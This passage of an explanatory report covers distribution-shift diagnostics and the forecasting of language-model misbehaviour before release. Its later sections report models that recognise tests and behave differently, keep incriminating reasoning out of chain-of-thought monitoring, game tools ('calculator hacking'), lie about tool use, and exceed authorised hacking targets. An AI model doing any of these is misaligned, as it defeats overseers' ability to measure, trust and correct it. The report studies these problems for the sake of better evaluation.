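The three numbers depend on which population is used to calculate them. The term for unfamiliar cases uses the clinic's error rates, so it includes some of the effect of the changed relation. With the hospital's error rates, it would be 0.073 instead of 0.102. An evaluator who measured the effect of the changed relation on the clinic's mix of patients would get 0.068 instead of 0.039, and one who used the hospital's mix would get 0.028. Each figure is correct for its own population. Cai and colleagues found that several definitions of the shared population led to similar conclusions, but these definitions all give more weight to cases that are common in both places.

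If the evaluator has outcomes for 1,000 patients from each place, the 0.039 has a standard error of about 0.019, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. A large term for harder or unfamiliar cases also doesn't prove that more data will help, because old patients' outcomes may be noisier.

### Employment in West Virginia and Maryland

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job. It was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. In two other experiments, they trained models only or mostly on people aged 25 and under, then tested them on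 the general population. The table gives the drop in accuracy from each cause, in percentage points.

| Shift | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The standard errors are all about one point or less, so the method clearly found the right kind of shift each time. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. Adding a variable can be cheaper than surveying enough people in Maryland to train a new model. However, a developer could not have identified the missing variable from the 6.29 points, and would still have had to think of education.

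The age experiments are a less convincing guide to remedies. For the model trained only on young people, Cai and colleagues recommend collecting data on older people, and training a new model on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. For the model whose data included too many young people, they recommend reweighting, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. But unfamiliar cases accounted for more than twice as much of that second model's drop in accuracy as harder familiar ones, which under their method is a reason to collect new data. They acknowledge that the division between unfamiliar and harder familiar cases can be somewhat arbitrary. A developer who finds a covariate shift may do better to try reweighting first, since it takes little work, and collect data if that fails.

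### The choice of inputs

Another experiment shows that the same drop can count as either kind of shift. Cai and colleagues studied two networks that classify land use in satellite images. The training images were from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. One network had ordinary training. The other, called DANN, also learned to represent old and new images so similarly that a classifier couldn't tell them apart. The researchers applied DISDE to each network's internal representation of the images instead of the pixels.

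| Network | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

DANN removed most of the covariate shift, as intended, but its accuracy still fell by almost as much as the other network's. Images that DANN represented similarly showed different land uses in the two periods. Both networks had the same photographs and correct answers, so the concept shift arose because DANN had discarded information. Leaving education out of the census data had a similar effect.

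A more detailed description of each case can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, but it also reduces the overlap between the populations. If the inputs included the name of the site, for example, no case would occur at both the hospital and the clinic. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the populations don't overlap, and proposes a replacement. If the hospital had treated no old patients, an error rate of 40% among the clinic's old patients would show that the model is bad for them, but not that the relation between inputs and outcome had changed.

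### Which patients are worse off, and why

DISDE works only for errors that evaluators can average over cases, and averages can hide opposite changes. If the error rate rose by 2 points for young patients and fell by 6.5 for old patients, DISDE's term for the changed relation between inputs and outcome would be almost zero.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that is right for 85% of patients in one hospital and 83% in another. This small drop could come from a 20-point fall in accuracy for a tenth of the patients, with no change for the rest. Their method, SHIFT, searches for such groups in two stages.

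Before testing, an expert chooses the smallest group size to consider and the largest acceptable drop in performance. The first stage then runs two tests on groups of at least that size. One checks whether the model's performance dropped by more than the acceptable amount in any group because the inputs changed, and the other checks whether it did so because the relation between inputs and outcome changed. In the earlier example, the error rate rose by 10 points among old patients and by 2 points among young ones. With a tolerance of 5 points and enough data, the second test should flag the old patients but not the young ones.

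The second stage looks for a simpler explanation. For example, the relation may have changed only with respect to one medication, so that a patient's new risk depends on their old risk and whether they take it. The method calculates how much performance would drop in each group if this were true. If no group's actual drop exceeds the calculated drop by more than the tolerance, the medication stays on a list of possible causes for an expert to check.

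The first stage raises an alarm only if there is enough evidence of harm, while the second drops a candidate explanation only if there is enough evidence against it. A small hospital may therefore have too few patients to rule out poor explanations. But yes-or-no tests need less data than estimates of each variable's contribution, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the variables cause one another. Singh and colleagues report that, on real data, the results led to targeted corrections that improved performance.

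Banks have to investigate when a credit score gets worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes checking the possible causes in a fixed order. The bank first checks whether sampling error could explain the drop, then whether its mix of products or sales channels changed, then whether borrowers changed within that mix. It attributes any remaining drop to deterioration of the model. This order puts the easier checks first, but the remainder will also include any mistakes in the earlier steps, such as poorly estimated weights. The evidence for this method so far comes from simulations.

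### When developers retrain the model

A model's performance can also change because its developers replaced it. Suppose they retrain a model from hospital A on images from hospital B's new scanners. The new model may be better for B and worse for A. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to separate the effect of the retraining from that of the data. They put an upper limit on how much the error in hospital A can have changed:

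size of the change in A ≤ old model's gap + new model's gap + discrepancy + shift penalty

Each model's gap is the difference between its error on its training sample and its error on the population the sample came from. The discrepancy is the difference between the old and new models' errors on their own training samples. The shift penalty is the difference between the new model's errors in the two hospitals. Anjidani and colleagues set an upper limit on this penalty by multiplying the distance between the two populations by a measure of how quickly the model's error changes when its inputs change.

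The discrepancy combines the effects of the change in data and of retraining. Suppose the old model errs on 8% of A's sample and 15% of B's, and the new model errs on 9% of B's. Moving from A's sample to B's raises the old model's error rate by 7 points, and retraining then lowers the error rate on B's sample by 6 points, leaving a discrepancy of 1 point. The developers can estimate a limit on the retraining effect without labels by comparing the two models' outputs on the same images.

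The result is a limit on the change, not an explanation of it. In this example, the discrepancy is only 1 point, but the method ignores the direction of the separate effects and counts them as 7 + 6 = 13 points. Adding two gaps of 2 points each and a shift penalty of 5 gives a limit of 22 points, although the error in hospital A might not have changed at all.

The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the model's sensitivity to its inputs, for which Anjidani and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile of measured sensitivities. That is normally below the maximum, so the guarantee will rarely hold strictly. They also derive a simpler score from the change in the model and the shift in the data, and report that it identified harmful updates well on image benchmarks. This score is probably more useful as a warning than the full limit is as a guarantee. Developers who still have labelled cases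 from hospital A can just test the new model on them.

TRACE assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both hospitals, so it can't be used to test whether that relation changed. It can still help developers decide whether to install a retrained model.

### Which shift is more common?

Researchers often say that covariate shift dominates in images and concept shift in tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason, which is that people label images consistently, so a picture of a cat gets the same label wherever it comes from. But a row in a table often leaves out something that affects the outcome, like smoking in the recovery-score example.

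*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that concept shift was the most common kind. Zeng and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs of US states, using three census datasets on income, moving house and public health insurance. They used DISDE to break down the drop in performance and found that concept shift again accounted for much of it.

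This evidence is narrower than it may appear, because all 7,650 pairs come from the same three tables. The graphs of how the drops divide include only the 500 pairs in each dataset with the largest drops from concept shift, so they can't show how common concept shift is among the rest. Hongseok Namkoong co-authored both studies and DISDE, so they are not fully independent. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) repeats the claim but, as a review, doesn't test it again.

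Gardner and colleagues found a different pattern. In their 15 tasks, several of them medical, the drop in accuracy was related to the change in how common the outcome was, but not clearly to their measures of covariate or concept shift. They suggest that covariate shift may explain most of the remaining drop, because changes in the models' predictions correlated 0.99 with changes in the inputs. This correlation is weak evidence, because the distribution of a fixed model's predictions can change only if the inputs change, however much the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

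The disagreement is partly about terminology. When influenza became rarer in the earlier example, a visitor with a fever and cough also became less likely to have it. Gardner and colleagues would call this a change in how common the outcome is, while DISDE would attribute at least some of the resulting errors to a changed relation. The studies also compare different populations. Zeng and colleagues compare states, whereas Gardner and colleagues mostly compare groups such as patients with different insurance or pupils at different schools.

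The satellite experiment supports the usual view for images, since the ordinary network's drop was almost entirely due to covariate shift. But the experiment covers only one dataset, and the argument about consistent labels is weaker for medical images, where trained graders may disagree or follow different rules. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classed four of eight prediction tasks as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture, but its method was coarse and never compared outcomes for the same inputs.

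*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that unrecorded variables cause several kinds of shift at once. If a hidden factor such as poverty affects both the recorded inputs and the outcome, a change in its frequency can change how common each input is, how common the outcome is, and how the two are related. The researchers measured these changes in eight datasets, including three on hospital readmission, diabetes and hypertension, and found all of them in every dataset.

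However, their figures for concept shift can't be accurate measures of its size. For seven of the datasets they are around 2, but a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information, so the measure can't exceed 1. Finding that all the shifts occur together also doesn't prove that a hidden variable caused them. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household may qualify in one state but not in another. If the rules count as an unrecorded variable, then any concept shift between two places involves one by definition.

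The idea is more useful as advice to record more about each case. Reddy and colleagues compared models that used all available variables against models that used only those with a clear causal effect on the outcome. Using all the variables raised the average accuracy of XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, from 81.2% to 85.2% on the original population and from 69.9% to 77.0% on the new one. The gap between the populations shrank from 11.3 to 8.2 points, so most of it remained. For medical data in particular, none of these studies reliably shows how much of a typical drop comes from concept shift, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the relation between inputs and outcome has stayed the same.

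### What unlabelled data cannot show

In the earlier case of the clinic with the reversed database, the inputs gave no sign of the concept shift. The same can happen when a disease becomes more common in one group of patients:

| | Young patients | Old patients | Disease among young | Disease among old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 60% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| This year | 60% | 40% | 10% | 60% |

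A model that predicts "healthy" for every patient was wrong for 18% of patients last year and is wrong for 30% this year. The patients' ages are the same in both years, so a monitor that uses only the ages could not detect the change.

Without outcomes, an evaluator can overcome this limit only by assuming something about how the inputs relate to the outcome. In the influenza example, 80% of people with the virus and 10% of people without it had a fever and cough. If the share of visitors with these symptoms falls from 24% to 11.4%, an evaluator who assumes those two rates still hold can calculate that influenza has fallen from 20% of visitors to 2%. But the symptoms would become equally rare if 20% still had influenza and a milder strain caused symptoms in only 17% of them. Only tests for the virus could distinguish these two explanations.

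With labels, the check is simple. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to guess which dataset a case came from. One sees the inputs and the other sees both the inputs and the outcome:

concept shift = loss of the classifier without outcomes − loss of the classifier with outcomes

If knowing the outcome makes it easier to guess which dataset an example came from, the relation between inputs and outcome must differ between the datasets. In the clinic, a classifier given only a patient's age can guess the year no better than chance. A classifier also given the diagnosis can learn that an old patient with the disease is twice as likely to come from this year as from last year. This lowers its loss by only about 0.027 bits, although the model's error rose by 12 points, so the difference in loss also measures the size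 of a shift and not the harm it does.

Oda's method can also detect a change in labeling instructions, which monitoring inputs cannot. If a developer tells graders to start counting partial help with a harmful request as a failure, a language model's failure rate will rise even if the requests and answers stay the same.

A few labelled cases may be enough to start repairing a model. Zeng and colleagues converted each row of a table into text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small network on those numbers. Retraining this network on 32 labelled cases from the new state improved performance on the insurance data by an average of 1.2 points across all pairs of states and 5.4 points across the 500 worst pairs.

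Finding out whether the relation changed can take far more labels, and they have to come from both places. In the DISDE example, the error rate among old patients rose from 30% in the hospital to 40% in the clinic. If the hospital's figure comes from 100 old patients, it has a standard error of 4.6 points. Even if the clinic checked thousands of its own old patients, the 10-point rise would be only slightly more than twice its standard error. To be surer that the relation had changed, the clinic would need results from more of the hospital's old patients.

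## Do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

A clinic can check a model's predictions against its own patients' outcomes, but nobody has used a new language model before its release, so its developer has to forecast its failures from tests. Evaluators disagree about what to test it on. Some would use ordinary requests in the proportions users send them, so that the failure rate in the test is also the forecast. Others would use requests likely to make the model fail, in order to find rare and severe failures.

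OpenAI's usual safety tests consist of real conversations in which earlier models answered badly. In the system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI describes these tests as "deliberately created to be difficult" and warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic. They might still show whether a new model is safer than the last one. Williams and colleagues compared them with *deployment simulation*, in which a new model answers real conversations recorded from an earlier one.

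### Replaying recorded conversations

The researchers take a random sample of users' messages to the current model. They delete everything after that message in each conversation and have the new model write the next answer. Another model, the grader, checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad answers is the forecast. After release, the same grader, with the same instructions, checks a sample of the new model's real answers.

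The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out corporate customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

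The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. None of them looked at the real outcomes until the next day. The forecasts in the main analysis were therefore blind to the outcomes, but not all of them were made before release. The researchers produced the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

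### Predicting the direction of a change

The simplest question is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). The comparison covers only 13 cases because hard prompts exist for only nine kinds of harmful content, and many of those rates changed little. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective forecasts.

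The simulation was right and the hard prompts wrong in five cases, all concerning either extremism or help with violent wrongdoing. In the three extremism cases, no model failed any of the hard prompts, so that test could not show a change, and the researchers counted it as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. The simulation's forecasts for extremism also depend on very few answers, since a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 means two or three cases in 200,000 conversations.

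The simulation's advantage is therefore plausible but less certain than it looks from the percentages. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts were right in 16.

### Predicting the rate

A forecast of the rate itself is more useful, since a developer can use it to estimate how many incidents to expect. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something.

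| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast from simulation | Forecast from hard prompts | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
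| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Hard prompts don't produce a rate for ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert their results. For each behaviour, they fitted a line to the three earlier models:

ln(real rate) = α × ln(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

Three points are very few for such a line. When GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7, but the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation did better than these forecasts for six of the nine behaviours, and on average (p = 0.047). However, the researchers found and corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result is not confirmatory. The forecasts they had registered before release did not significantly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.13).

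The study also included an even simpler forecast, that every rate would stay as it was for GPT-5.2. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66). The average comes from a score that rewards forecasts for making the observed number of failures likely. If the real rate is r, a forecast p does worse than a forecast b by approximately

r × ln(b/p) + p − b

For calculator hacking, this is 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56 per 100,000 answers. For extremism, it is about −1.3, which favours the simulation. Calculator hacking therefore affects the score about 40 times as much, even though the no-change forecast for extremism was off by a factor of five. The score depends mostly on common behaviours and ignores how harmful each one is. The simulation's large loss on inventing facts almost cancels its large gain on lying about tools, and calculator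 hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast has about the same median error. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation comes to 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. Both correlations are high mainly because common and rare misbehaviours stayed that way.

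Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But developers learn which rates changed only after release, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on the rates that changed. Before release, a developer would see that the simulation predicted a change of at least that factor from GPT-5.2's real rates for eight behaviours. Four of these rates then changed that much in the predicted direction. Calculator hacking tripled, although the simulation had predicted a sixfold drop.

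### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test

The simulation underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. There are two possible reasons for such an error. Users may have talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than to GPT-5.2, or the test environment may have differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

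real rate / forecast = (real rate / new simulated rate) × (new simulated rate / forecast)

The first factor compares conversations from the same model's users, so a difference must come from the environment or from chance. The second compares different conversations in the same environment. Suppose the forecast is 8 per 100,000, the new simulation gives 10, and the real rate is 40. The forecast was too low by a factor of 5, which is a factor of 4 from the environment multiplied by 1.25 from the conversations. The two factors can also partly cancel. If one is 4 and the other 0.5, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 2.

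The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test answers were generated with different software from that serving ChatGPT's users, and they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive because it occurs only when the model uses a browser.

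OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But all the models come from one series released over a few months. A model with very different abilities could change the conversations much more.

Developers can do part of this check before release by simulating the current model and comparing the result with its known rate. GPT-5.2's real rate of harassment was 56.0, but the simulation estimated 37.6. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4. The same correction would have improved only four of the nine forecasts for which the paper gives these figures, so errors in the environment don't carry over reliably from one model to the next.

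Agents are harder to test before release because their next step depends on what their tools return. A developer can't recreate every file and website as it was, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 programming tasks from OpenAI's employees. They gave this model the original record of each task, the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

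A version of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the imitating model had no such help, and in 49.5% when that model had all of the help, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might still notice differences, and the study doesn't compare its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, with real outcomes.

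### Changes from week to week

A release's rate of misbehaviour changes over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more between weeks of the same release than between one release and the next, although the largest changes came with new releases. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the instructions that precede every conversation.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates over only two weeks, starting a week after release. More conversations from those two weeks would make the rates more precise for that period but would not show how typical it was, just as the 25 blood pressure readings from one afternoon do not show how typical that afternoon was. They based their forecasts on conversations from the whole previous release, and suggest using the most recent ones instead.

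### Testing with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The new simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, only slightly better than chance.

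Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and called the predictions "surprisingly accurate". The correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a failure's rate will double. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the others. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

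Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of these prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. For the 11 models that Anthropic's automated audit had also covered, the resulting ranking was almost identical to the audit's. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both may simply measure general quality, since the audit looks for severe misbehaviour in artificial scenarios and WildChat contains mostly everyday chat. They also note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI.

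### When a model recognises a test

Most worryingly, models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

This is a shift in the inputs, which the classifier method from the hospital example can measure. Given equal numbers of each, the detector would correctly distinguish standard tests from real conversations about 97% of the time, but simulated conversations from real ones only about half the time. Its reasoning suggests that it mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

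A test that a model can recognise is misleading only if recognition changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as real and 0.1% of the cases it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of test cases correctly, it will misbehave in 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1%, or about 0.11% of them. If it also classifies 5.4% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in about 0.95% of real conversations, almost nine times the rate in testing.

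Researchers look for this effect in the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of records from tests for scheming and cheating, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of these test records, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The monitoring models also classified such reasoning as affecting GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the tests than in simulated conversations.

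The experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research (a company that tests models for deception) is stronger evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it misbehaved more. OpenAI states in a later post on such reasoning that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that some training meant to improve alignment at least doubled one model's awareness of tests. Ivanov writes on the forum LessWrong that Apollo gave strong awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

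Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did. This isn't necessarily reassuring, because the newer model may have noticed tests less often or may have noticed them without writing this down. METR (2026), an independent organisation that also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model reasoned a good deal about the test environment. METR warns that much less bad behaviour in future models could mean that they have learned to evade detection. Checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional tests before release don't provide.

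Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, argues that if a model can recognise an audit and conceal its aims, evaluators should expect it to pass whether or not it is misaligned. Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would always pass. If a misaligned model would pass 10% of the time, a pass should lower the evaluator's estimate to about 1%, but if a misaligned model would pass 95% of the time, a pass should lower it only to 9.5%.

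Deployment simulation removes most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested, which is perhaps its clearest advantage over standard tests. The detector couldn't tell simulated conversations from real ones, but a future model, or one with a strong reason to look for differences, might be able to.

### A grader's mistakes on both sides

Williams and colleagues used the same grader for the forecasts and the outcomes. This makes the two comparable, but it also hides any mistake the grader makes in both. If s is the share of bad answers that it catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then

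measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If the grader misses half of all bad answers and flags no good ones, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is 20. False alarms can also make a relative change look smaller. If the grader wrongly flags 10 good answers in 100,000, a rise in the true rate from 1 to 3 will look like a rise from 11 to 13. The measured rate for extremism was below 1 for GPT-5.2, so the rate of false alarms in that category must also have been below 1. The measured rate for inventing facts was above 300, so the results leave room for many more false alarms in that category.

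When a language model judges answers, its verdicts can also depend on things other than the answers. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge the same 1,520 answers with and without a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. When one judge was told that high scores would lead to release to millions of users, the share of subtly harmful answers it called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Its written reasoning never mentioned the consequences.

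That judge's settings allowed some random variation, which may explain part of the fall. The other two judges ran at temperature 0 and became 4 to 7 points more lenient on the same type of answer. OpenAI kept its grader's instructions fixed, so an effect like this would probably distort the forecast and the outcome equally, and comparing them would not reveal it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader also read the chain of thought to detect dishonesty, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information there. If the grader relied on that reasoning, the number of flags may have fallen partly because misbehaviour was harder to detect.

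### New failures and outside replication

Williams and colleagues also tested whether simulation could reveal failures that nobody had listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and their automated search would have found it before release. They found no other new misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic during the study, so the only evidence that the search works is one fairly common example. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. This estimate assumes that the search finds every new type that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

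Old conversations can reveal a new failure only if they give the model a chance to fail that way. For example, people who talked to a model without a certain tool didn't ask it to use that tool. The simulation also covers only one answer at a time, so it misses how users react to the new model's answers, although preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

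Hard tests can put a model in situations that recorded chats don't contain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These rates don't measure how often either model will do this in use. Because OpenAI wrote the test after the incident, it shows that developers can check for a failure they know about, but not that they would have foreseen it.

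Some failures may become visible only after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, proposes looking for them in users' responses to a model's answers. A complaint can point to a kind of mistake that nobody had written a grader for.

No outside team appears to have replicated the forecasting results, which would require a company's private conversations from before and after a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes further forecasts from ChatGPT and internal traffic, but these come from the same developer. The nearest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), about customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. The bank's simulations ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration. Its engineers relied on results with real customers to decide what to release.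 This supports using simulation to find bugs, but it doesn't test whether simulation can predict how often a model will misbehave.

### Systems that keep learning in use

All these forecasts assume that the model stays the same after the test. Some systems continue to learn from the cases they handle, so the version people use may differ from the one evaluators tested. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post offensive messages. Tests of its first answers could not have shown what it would learn from people who were trying to corrupt it.

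A system can also learn errors when nobody is trying to corrupt it, because its own decisions affect the data. Suppose 40% of patients with certain blood results will develop sepsis if doctors don't treat them early, and a program raises an alarm whenever the risk is above 30%. The alarm leads doctors to treat these patients early, and only 20% develop sepsis. If the program then learns from the new records without knowing who received early treatment, it will estimate the risk at 20% and stop raising the alarm. Without the alarm, doctors will stop treating these patients early and the rate will return to 40%, even though the test before release was correct.

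Developers can test the learning process as well as the first version. They can start with an old version, let it learn from February's records, test it on March's, and repeat this for later months. This shows how much performance usually changes with each update. It doesn't fully solve the sepsis problem, because the old records show what happened under the old program's alarms, not what would have happened under the new one's.

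Most language models' weights don't change while people use them, but the system around the model can. Some assistants save notes about a user and read them in later conversations, so the same request can get a different answer after months of use. A test that replays only the current conversation would miss this.

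## What a safety evaluation should test for

Evaluators can use all four starting points, because each deals with errors that tests based on the others can't detect. The table lists nine sources of error with a test for each.

| Source of error | Test | Figure to report | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group gap | Score each group separately and draw learning curves | Error rate and interval for each group | Collect more cases, record new variables or restrict the use |
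| Wrong target | Compare people who are equally ill by a second measure | Difference in their scores | Change what the model predicts |
| Within-individual variability | Measure a few hundred people twice | Standard deviation within a person, share of people whose result changes | Average several readings |
| Run-to-run variation | Repeat each request | Failure rate for each request | Add safeguards for certain requests |
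| Grader error | Have people check a random sample of verdicts, and rotate graders | Share of failures missed, share of good answers flagged | Correct or replace the grader |
| Covariate shift | Compare the inputs in development and use | Share of each kind of case in both | Reweight the test or collect labels |
| Concept shift | Label the same kinds of cases in both places | Change in error for each kind | Retrain on new labels or add a variable |
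| Test environment | Simulate the current model, whose real failure rate is known | Real rate divided by simulated rate | Repair the environment before relying on forecasts |
| Rare failure | Oversample risky inputs and search for failures | Weighted rate, or the bound of 3/n | Release, restrict or hold back the model |

The last column helps evaluators decide which tests to skip. A hospital shouldn't pay for a test if it would install the same model in the same way whatever the result.

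### The order of work

Evaluators should begin by writing down what the model is for and who will use it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine national governments and the European Union), likewise tells evaluators to define their purpose and what they are measuring before they run any tests.

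According to Mirugwe, the Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. An evaluator who had written down that the model should warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, when a warning is most useful, would have known to test it on the earlier data.

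The next step is to fix the thresholds, before anyone has seen a result and has a reason to move them. Each threshold needs a number and a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of 85% for women, and a product catches 122 of 139 women with the disease. Its estimated sensitivity is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 92%. The product passes if the hospital looks only at the estimate, but fails if the whole interval has to lie above 85%. If the hospital chooses the rule after seeing the result, it can pick the outcome it prefers. Some thresholds also need to be set in pairs. A chatbot that refuses every request will meet any limit on harmful answers, so the developer should also limit refusals of harmless requests.

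The evaluator can then score the model for each group and repeat some of the measurements in the same round. The repeats show whether a gap between groups is larger than the variation between repeated measurements of the same people.

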